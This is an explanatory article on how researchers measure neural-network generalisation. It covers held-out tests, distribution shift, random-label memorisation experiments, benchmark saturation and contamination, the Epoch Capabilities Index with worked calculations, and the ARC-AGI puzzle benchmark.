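# Measuring how well neural networks generalise: breadth of tasks, tests under changed conditions, and length of task

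## What generalisation is and why it has no single measure

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training procedure sets these values by running the network on examples and shifting each value slightly so that the output comes closer to the desired one. The network's builders already have the answers to these examples, so good performance on them is of little use in itself. They want the network to *generalise*, which means to do well on cases that its training did not contain.

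Researchers agree that generalisation matters but disagree about how to measure it. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on generalisation in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They found little agreement on what good generalisation looks like, which types exist, or which to test first.

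### Training set, held-out test and gap

Suppose a programmer has 10,000 photographs, each with the label "cat" or "dog", and wants a network that can tell the two apart. She picks 8,000 at random as the *training set* and keeps the other 2,000 away from the training procedure as a *held-out test*. After training, the network labels 99% of the training photographs correctly and 93% of the held-out ones. The difference is the *generalisation gap*:

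gap = accuracy on training cases − accuracy on unseen cases = 99% − 93% = 6 percentage points

The gap should be read together with the test accuracy, because a small gap does not by itself mean a program performs well. A program that flips a coin scores about 50% on both sets, so its gap is about zero.

The 93% is also only an estimate. The programmer would like to know the accuracy over every photograph of this kind that anyone might take, but she cannot compute that. Her sample of 2,000 photographs gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way.

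There is a stronger assumption in the set-up, which is that future photographs will resemble the pile. The random split guarantees this for the held-out test but not for anything else. If the network goes to work on a security camera that films at night, the conditions differ from those of its training, and researchers call such a difference a *distribution shift*. In symbols, write x for a photograph and y for its label. The probability of meeting a given pair is

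p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

and a shift means that p(x, y) differs between training and use. The night camera changes p(x), the kinds of picture that turn up. A change in p(y | x) means that the same picture now calls for a different label, as it would if the new owner of the system wanted wolves filed under "dog".

### Labels that carry no information

A network can get 99% of its 8,000 training photographs right without having learned anything about cats and dogs that helps it with new photographs. Setting 2,000 photographs aside lets us check whether it has.

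In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on random labels that had no relation to the pictures. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane", an example from the paper's updated version, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021). They kept the network's design, size and training settings the same, and compared the results with those from training on the true labels. The figures below are for a small version of Inception, a network design for image recognition, and for a simpler network with three hidden layers.

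| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 |
| Three-layer network | true | 100% | 52.39% | 47.61 |
| Three-layer network | random | 100% | 10.48% | 89.52 |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. When trained on random labels, both networks reproduced all 50,000 labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. In the two rows with true labels, both networks also have perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy differs by 33 points.

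The result also held for the larger pictures in ImageNet, a collection with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% accuracy on random training labels and 0.11% on the test, where guessing gives 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues also randomised a gradually increasing fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, while the error on new pictures rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) asked what one can deduce from a network's training performance about fresh examples, and wrote that the answer could be "nothing at all".

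One might still hope to do without a test by calculating, from the design of the network, how far its training accuracy deserves trust. Statistical learning theory offers several quantities for this purpose. One of them, Rademacher complexity, is close to being a random-label experiment in mathematical form:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here the xᵢ are the n training inputs, each σᵢ is a coin flip worth +1 or −1, h ranges over all the functions that the network could compute, and E is the average over the coin flips. If R is near 0, no setting of the network can match random answers, so a good fit to real answers is evidence of a real pattern. The experiments suggest that R is about 1 for these networks, which means that they can match any answers and that the theory's limit on the gap is too loose to exclude anything. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any quantity that comes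 out the same on true and random labels cannot measure generalisation.

A network trained on true labels can generalise while also memorising, where *memorisation* means giving correct answers that depend on having stored particular training examples. The 85.75% in the table is real generalisation, by a network with ample room to store every training example. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that, on pictures of handwritten digits with some noise examples mixed in, the best results on unseen pictures required a larger network. A possible explanation offered there is that the spare capacity absorbs the noise without disturbing what the network learns from the real examples. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training example an extra random label, added a component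 to the network to predict it, and used that component's success to measure memorisation. They then trained networks in a way that lowered this measure. Generalisation improved in some cases and worsened in others, depending on the data and the training set-up. So a measurement of memorisation cannot replace a measurement of generalisation either. Measuring generalisation requires testing the network on new cases, and the result depends greatly on which cases are chosen.

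### Three questions under one name

"Does it generalise?" can mean at least three things. For the cat-and-dog network, the first is whether it works on more photographs like those in the pile, which the held-out test measures. The second is whether it still does the same job when conditions change, such as at night or with a cheap camera. The third is whether it can take on a kind of task that its training did not include, such as judging from a photograph whether the animal is ill.

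Doing well on similar photographs is little evidence that a network will do well under changed conditions. If most of the dogs in the pile stand on grass and most of the cats lie on sofas, a network that detects grass will do well on the held-out photographs too, because they came from the same pile. Hupkes and colleagues describe a real case from language research, in which models had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Several teams found that models could often answer correctly from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the examples had left patterns in them. For instance, a negation was a sign that the right answer was "contradiction". Models that relied on these patterns did poorly on collections that other people had put together.

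In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, arranged such cases on a spectrum. *Local* generalisation means handling new examples from a known source, as a classifier of cats and dogs does. *Broad* generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations that the system's makers could not foresee, as when a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Extreme* generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet found it only in living beings. These levels do not exactly match the three questions above, because Chollet counts handling disturbances that the makers anticipated as local generalisation.

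Chollet also distinguishes cases that are new to the system from cases that are new to both the system and its developer. If the programmer foresaw night photographs and wrote a special rule for them, the program's success on them reflects her foresight. Chollet therefore objects to tests whose tasks developers know in advance, however many tasks there are. Developers can prepare a system for each task, and the score then reflects that preparation.

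In practice the three questions overlap. Recognising a pencil drawing of a cat could count as the same task under changed conditions or as the start of a new one, and there is no formal boundary between the two.

### Degrees instead of a pass mark

Suppose an animal shelter will accept the network only if it sorts 95% of photographs correctly. Versions that score 60%, 80% and 94% all fail, so recording only the verdict hides nearly all of the progress. Versions that score 96% and 99.5% both pass, though the first makes eight times as many mistakes as the second. The pass mark can also be disputed, even when it looks natural, such as a human score. Hupkes and colleagues recount that by 2019 language models had reached or passed human scores on a wide range of tests, and that researchers then found simple variations on which such models failed.

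A graded measure gives more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. It allows comparisons between two systems that both fail, shows how fast results improve from year to year, and can show at what point performance starts to fall. But graded scores are harder to interpret. A difference of two points can't be interpreted without a margin of error, and many tests don't report one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences and found that only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical comparisons. Equal steps on the scale also may not represent equal advances. Going from 50% to 60% may be much easier than going from 89% to 99%, or much harder.

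Researchers now track generalisation on three main scales. *Breadth* is how many different kinds of task a system can do, and how well it does them. *Loss under shift* is how much its performance falls when the conditions of a known task change. *Length of task* is how long or complex a task it can complete.

### Why no universal benchmark exists

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no single test covers everything, or could. Such a test would make separate scales unnecessary. By a *benchmark* they mean a dataset and a scoring method that a research community adopts to compare methods. Their title comes from a children's book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include a Tall Hall and a Carrot Room, and a last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue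 that benchmarks claiming to test general ability are limited in the same way, because each holds a finite collection that somebody put together, usually from whatever was easy to get.

Nobody has an agreed list of "all tasks" from which to draw a fair sample. It isn't clear what counts as one task. Telling cats from dogs might be one task, a small part of recognising animals, or several hundred tasks if every breed counts separately. Chollet considers only tasks within human experience, but there is no agreed list of those either. In the review by Bean and colleagues, more than a quarter of the benchmarks took at least some of their questions from material chosen for convenience, which can bias a result in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy when a mathematics exam forbids calculators, so a good score on that exam would not predict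 performance on larger numbers.

Even with a list of tasks, someone would have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose model A scores 90 on recognising animals and 40 on arithmetic, and model B scores 60 on both. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 60. If arithmetic counts three times as much, B leads by 60 to 52.5. The right weighting depends on what the user wants the system for, so it can't be determined from the data.

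Large language models pose a further obstacle because outsiders mostly do not know what the training data contained, and so cannot tell whether a case is new. Psychologists check whether a child has grasped a rule of grammar by asking, for example, for the plural of an invented word. Hupkes and colleagues point out that with a language model, it is hard to establish that the word was absent from the training text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of the companies that develop such models, lists training data among the subjects on which they disclose least, and also finds their reporting of overlap between training and test data inadequate.

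European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in March 2026, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so, while some small open-source teams had. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the European Union's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies without such summaries on 29 August 2026. Even if every developer complied, the summaries would seldom show whether a particular exam question was in the training data, because they describe sources in bulk.

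Questions from published tests, or their answers, end up in training data because researchers put benchmarks on the web, other people copy and discuss them, and developers collect text from the web. This is called *contamination*, and Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. In the cat-and-dog example, it would be as if some of the 2,000 held-out photographs had slipped back into the training set and nobody knew how many. Benchmarks can also affect models more slowly, without any copying, because a field that works for years to raise its score on one benchmark keeps the methods that happen to suit it.

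Popular benchmarks also become less useful through *saturation*, when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. A score always reflects both the model and its *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test. In the paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model could use a calculator. Bean and colleagues recommend building such help into the benchmark itself, so that differences in set-up are not mistaken for differences in ability.

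All these difficulties concern what a score is evidence for. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. It is hard to establish for qualities like "reasoning" or "generality", which nobody can observe directly and which people define differently. In the 2025 review, nearly half of the benchmarks that defined their subject used a contested definition. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts such qualities with a person's height, which can be measured directly, and describes an indirect check that psychologists have used since the 1950s. If several tests of mathematics all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and their scores should correlate less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

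## Adding up many tasks: from GLUE to the Epoch Capabilities Index

The obvious way to measure breadth is to give a system many different tests and average the scores. Raji and colleagues trace the comparison of methods on shared test data back to the 1980s, when researchers used it to show how well a method performed in practice. Researchers have since built increasingly broad collections of tests and treated the average score as a sign of general ability. Measuring breadth this way has proved difficult, partly because models keep reaching the top of each collection's scale and partly because it isn't clear what the average estimates.

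### How quickly the collections filled up

In 2018 Wang, Singh and colleagues published *GLUE*, a set of nine tasks on English sentences, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. A system's GLUE score is its average over the tasks. About a year later the best systems passed the human score. An overlapping team released *SuperGLUE*, with eight harder tasks, in 2019. Systems from Microsoft and Google passed its human score in January 2021.

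*MMLU*, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), was much wider, with about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, got 44% right, compared with 25% for guessing. OpenAI reported 86% for its successor GPT-4 in March 2023. *BIG-bench* (2022) pooled more than 200 tasks from several hundred researchers. Later that year Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of them on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. In the same paper, they asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, and the best model then beat the average rater on 17 of the 23.

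Newer collections use questions that only specialists can answer. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in January 2025, has about 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Leading models scored below 10% at publication, and in November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

Progress was faster still on Tier 4, the hardest level of *FrontierMath*, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The best score rose from about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first refers to the original 50 problems and the second to a set of 43 that the benchmark's owner, Epoch AI, corrected in June 2026 after finding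 errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch. It says benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate.

### What an average over tasks estimates

If a model scores 70% on average over 50 tasks, that is a fact about those 50 tasks. It becomes a measure of breadth only if it also predicts how the model would do on others. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make this explicit by defining a model's generality as

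E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(M, t) is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over all the tasks of interest. A benchmark is then a sample from Q, and its average estimates E(M) in the way that an opinion poll estimates the result of an election. They prefer this to any measure of "intelligence" because it requires neither a fixed list of essential tasks nor a hidden property behind the scores.

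They also give a theorem that the error of the estimate shrinks by a factor of about √n when the benchmark contains n tasks instead of one, with m questions in each. With 100 tasks, the error would be about a tenth of what it is with one.

The derivation has a gap, however. Two things can make the average wrong. Each task has only a limited number of questions, and the tasks in the sample may be easier or harder for the model than tasks in general. An intermediate step of the proof includes both errors, and there the second one falls only as the number of tasks rises. The final formula keeps a single term that falls with n × m, as if extra questions on the old tasks were as good as new tasks. A more careful version is

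standard error = √( τ²/n + σ²/(n·m) )

where τ is the spread of the model's true scores from task to task and σ is the spread for a single question. Take τ = 20 percentage points, σ = 50 and m = 100. With one task the standard error is 20.6 points, and with 25 tasks it is 4.1. So the factor of √n survives, but the error is about four times the 1 point that the second term alone would give. Raising the number of questions per task from 100 to 10,000 only brings it down to 4.0.

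All of this assumes that the tasks are independent draws from Q, and real collections do not satisfy that. Their tasks often share a format, a source and a team of authors. A model that happens to be good at four-option exams will do better than its true average on all of them together. If ρ is the correlation between these deviations for any two tasks, the first term in the formula becomes

τ² · (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n

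With ρ = 0.2 and plenty of questions per task, 25 tasks give a standard error of 9.6 points, compared with 4.0 if the tasks were independent. Going to 100 tasks lowers it only to 9.1, compared with 2.0 for independent tasks, and it stays above 8.9 however many tasks are added. The value of ρ is invented, but any positive value creates a floor of this kind. Adding tasks therefore improves a collection mainly when they are unlike the ones it already has.

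The distribution Q is a bigger problem because there is no agreed list of tasks to draw from, and adding more convenient tasks does not reduce the bias from picking them for convenience. Dhar and colleagues ask only for "a diverse and representative sample of tasks" at the time of testing, but a sample can be representative only of a defined population. Without one, it is safer to read an average as a summary of the tasks tested than as an estimate of general ability.

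An average also discards the pattern of successes and failures. One system might solve every easy task and no hard ones, while another with the same average fails at random. Dhar and colleagues therefore propose plotting the share of tasks solved at each level of difficulty, an idea they take from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021). They use 1/S, where S is the spread of this curve, as a second definition of generality. The curve is useful, but 1/S as they define it gives higher scores to systems that can do only easy tasks. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond has S = 0.82. One that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has S = 9.13, so it counts as about eleven times less general, although it can do everything the first one can.

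### Grading breadth in levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) tries to define grades of breadth directly, and rates breadth separately from performance. It compares performance with that of skilled adults: "competent" means at least as good as the median, "expert" the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. A system about as good as an unskilled person is "emerging". Breadth has just two values, narrow and general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 are rated emerging and general. Rating the two separately prevents a common confusion between being very good at something and being good at many things. But two values can't show a system gradually becoming broader, and the paper leaves the choice of tasks to later work.

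Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade breadth more finely. They describe AI agents by four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They divide generality into five degrees, from a system that does one specialised task to one that covers the whole range of human cognitive work. The degrees are ordered, but the scale doesn't define how far apart they are, and two evaluators could easily disagree about a system in the middle.

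Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) produce a number in *A Definition of AGI*. They start from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, and take ten broad abilities from it:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- seeing
- hearing
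- speed

Each ability counts for 10%, and 100% represents the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 57%.

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it does not keep what it learns from one session to the next. A system that scored 5.7 out of 10 on every ability would have the same total but be very different to work with. The total also depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would drop to about 51%.

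### One scale for models that took different tests

All these methods need every system to take the same tests. This is impossible over several years, because old models score zero on tests that are hard enough for today's models, which get nearly full marks on the tests that suited the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, on a single scale. Epoch AI regularly updates the result and publishes it as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

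Their method is a variant of the *item response model*, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The usual version works with single questions. Ho and colleagues use whole benchmarks, because results for single questions are often unavailable. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

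C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the benchmark's slope. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, and it approaches 100% as C rises above D and 0% as C falls below it. The slope controls how sharply the score changes with capability. It is large when the questions are all about equally hard, so that a small increase in capability takes a model from failing the benchmark to passing it, and small when the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

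Only the scores are known at the start, so the procedure must recover C, D and α from them. This works because some models have taken several benchmarks. Say that benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 1 and that one model scores 73% on X and 27% on Y. Solving the formula for C − D gives

C − D = ln( score / (1 − score) )

which is +1 for X and −1 for Y. So Y is 2 units harder than X, whatever the capability of the model. With this link in place, one can compare a model that has taken only X with a model that has taken only Y. When several models overlap, their scores also reveal the slopes.

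Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth. They excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then found the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, using least squares with a small penalty on extreme values.

The scores alone don't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the public index, Epoch rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The index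 has no upper limit, and its scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which keeps the curve but estimates it with Bayesian statistics, giving each model a range of plausible values instead of a single best guess. The entry rule is also stricter. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the curve contain little information. The two anchor models have no margin of error because their values are fixed by definition, and the margins of all other models are relative to them.

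### Which benchmarks go in

The capability C depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. There are 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues concede that the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Of the five benchmarks Epoch ran itself for the 2025 paper, three tested mathematics, one science and one programming. If models improve faster in mathematics and programming than in other kinds of work, the index will rise faster than an index of all useful work would.

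To see how much the choice of benchmarks affects the trend, Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. With the full set, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, and 95% of the repeats gave a yearly gain between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. But every random subset comes from the same collection, so the test can't detect gaps in the collection as a whole.

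Their method also does not correct for duplicate benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the index without adding any data. Including several similar mathematics contests would have much the same effect.

Developers could also inflate the index by working towards the benchmarks in it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that benchmarks are cheap enough for developers to run regularly while they are still building a model, which gives them the opportunity to do this. Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks on which a major developer had published a result with ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the average rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences just as large, so the result isn't statistically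 significant. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A model's score can also depend on who runs the test. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI tested the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, and it suspects that different test settings caused the difference. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards so that the index does not rely only on developers' own figures. However, when Ho and colleagues had several scores for the same model under different settings, they kept the highest one in the 2025 dataset, which favours models that many people have tested.

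### Two models, two benchmarks

Epoch's figures for two benchmarks illustrate the calculation. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning exercises, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08.

Model A has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%. Model B has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%. Solving the curve for C gives

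C = D + ln( score / (1 − score) ) / α

A: 145.4 + ln(0.25 / 0.75) / 0.21 = 145.4 − 5.2 = 140.2

B: 145.4 + ln(0.59 / 0.41) / 0.08 = 145.4 + 4.5 = 149.9

B is almost 10 points ahead, although the two models have no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 40% for A on WeirdML and about 72% for B on ARC-AGI.

| | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Index score |
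|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% (actual) | 40% (predicted) | 140.2 |
| Model B | 72% (predicted) | 59% (actual) | 149.9 |

The slopes determine how much each score counts. If B had done 5 percentage points better on WeirdML, its index score would rise by about 2.6 points. The same improvement for A on ARC-AGI would raise its index score by only about 1.2 points. A steep benchmark therefore gives a more precise estimate of a model's capability, if that capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty.

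Suppose B scores 60% on ARC-AGI instead of the predicted 72%. That score alone implies a capability of 147.3, while its WeirdML score still implies 149.9, so no single value of C produces both scores. If both tests are equally noisy, the best compromise is about 147.7, which is closer to the ARC-AGI estimate because that benchmark is steeper. The index would report only the 147.7, and a reader couldn't tell that B is better at machine-learning exercises than at puzzles.

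Real models show the same unevenness. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite Burnham (2025), who found that two numbers for each model explain most of the differences in benchmark scores. The first is close to the index. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", distinguishes models that are strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

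Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really describe a model's abilities, but they use it because it is simple and predicts scores fairly well. On average, it accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with results for more than 40 models, and 71% on all benchmarks with results for more than 25. This doesn't prove that a single general ability exists inside the models. Dhar and colleagues point out that scores on different tasks can rise together because the tasks make overlapping demands, and larger models with better training would show the same pattern. The index would still work as a summary, but only of abilities that the benchmarks cover. None of the 38 benchmarks appears to test whether a model remembers things between sessions, so GPT-5's zero for this in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues has no effect on its index score.

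### The series since GPT-4

The table shows some of the models that led the index when they came out, with the values Epoch AI gave in late summer 2026. Each interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Model | Developer | Release | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
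| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, on a page that bears the model's name.

The intervals are too wide to rank models with similar scores. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, score within one point of each other, and each has an interval about six points wide. The gap between GPT-4 and any of them is far larger than the uncertainty.

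Epoch recalculates the whole table whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. An earlier Epoch AI page had Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, almost a point higher than in the table above. A point is less than a month of progress at the recent rate, so revisions of this size hardly affect the long trend, but they matter when comparing scores from different editions of the table. The anchors also hide some revisions. If new results made GPT-5 look weaker, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would change instead.

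New benchmarks also lead to revisions. When hardly any model can do a benchmark, nearly all its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a wide range of difficulty estimates fit about equally well. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks for this reason. FrontierMath Tier 4 was near the top of their list in late 2025, and within a year models had nearly completed a corrected version.

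### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the leading models. The best fit had the lines meeting in April 2024. The leading scores rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. The researchers had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the pace at least doubled, so this one narrowly missed the threshold.

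They also tested the method on artificial data. When the data contained a doubling of the pace and a moderate amount of noise, the method found the change within two to three months. But when the data contained no change, the method still reported a change in 38% of cases on average, so the break in the real data is weak evidence on its own. Epoch AI later announced that the pace had accelerated by 90% in April 2024. It noted that growth in the time horizon, a separate measure based on the length of tasks, also sped up that year, though by 40% and in October.

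Epoch usually attributes this to the arrival of *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Epoch calculates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

This explanation does not fully fit the dates, because the break in April came five months before the first reasoning model. In Epoch's table, the best score among models without reasoning training also rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by about 11 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Something besides reasoning training seems to have contributed to the faster progress, though the second period lasted only eight months.

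The pace before 2024 is the least certain part of the comparison. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4 scored 120.8, the leading score rose by about 7 points a year up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and if it scored 130.1, the leading score did not rise at all. The rate since September 2024 is twice the faster of these rates, so the index supports an acceleration, but the early scores are consistent with a doubling or any larger increase.

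## ARC-AGI: puzzles that cannot be prepared for

A model can score higher on the Epoch index by improving at tasks that its developers knew about and trained it for. Chollet objected to tests of this kind in 2019, arguing that developers can produce skill at any fixed task by using enough training data or by writing their own knowledge into the program. A program that looked up the best reply to every chess position would play perfectly but could do nothing else. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

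### The definition and what the benchmark leaves out

Without the weights that it gives to different tasks, Chollet's formula is an average, over a range of tasks, of

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

All the terms except skill refer to the shortest program that would solve the task. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of that program that the shortest solution to the training cases does not provide. *Priors* are the share that the system had at the start. *Experience* is the relevant information that it took in while learning.

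Suppose two systems reach equal skill at a new game. Both started with 0.1 of the solution, but system A needed experience worth 0.3 and system B needed 0.9. Adding these gives denominators of 0.4 for A and 1.0 for B, so A counts as 2.5 times as intelligent on this game, though an ordinary test would give them equal marks.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, approximates the definition through its design. Its puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that one shape can lie inside another. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few demonstrations, which limits the solver's experience.

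The benchmark's score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it measures skill. A model trained on a million similar puzzles gets the same mark for a correct answer as one trained on none. The score therefore indicates how efficiently a system learns only if systems cannot prepare for the puzzles in advance.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that his definition captures everything people intuitively mean by the word.

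### A sample puzzle, the test sets and the human scores

The puzzles are grids of up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. Language models usually receive them as numbers, one for each colour. Here is a small invented example, with two demonstrations and a test:

```
2 2 0 0       2 2 0 0
2 0 0 4   →   2 0 0 0
0 0 0 4       0 0 0 0

2 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
0 0 6 6   →   0 0 6 6
0 0 6 6       0 0 6 6

0 5 5 0
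0 0 0 0   →   ?
8 8 8 0
```

The first demonstration fits several rules: keep colour 2, keep the object in the top left corner, or keep the largest object. Only the last of these also fits the second demonstration, so the answer is a grid with only the row of 8s. A solver must get every cell right.

Anyone can study the public puzzles online. The organisers test commercial models on a *semi-private* set, so those puzzles pass through the developers' servers. They keep a *private* set for a contest in which programs run without internet access.

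*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives human scores of 97% and 98% for ARC-AGI-1. For its successor, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested more than 400 untrained people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of these puzzles therefore applies to the group as a whole, and a typical person would score lower.

### How the first two versions fell

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) recounts the benchmark's history. The Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the benchmark and its contests. In the first contest in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry of 2024 reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's parameters on each puzzle's demonstrations before the network answers. Reasoning models,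 starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, then made rapid progress on the first version of the benchmark.

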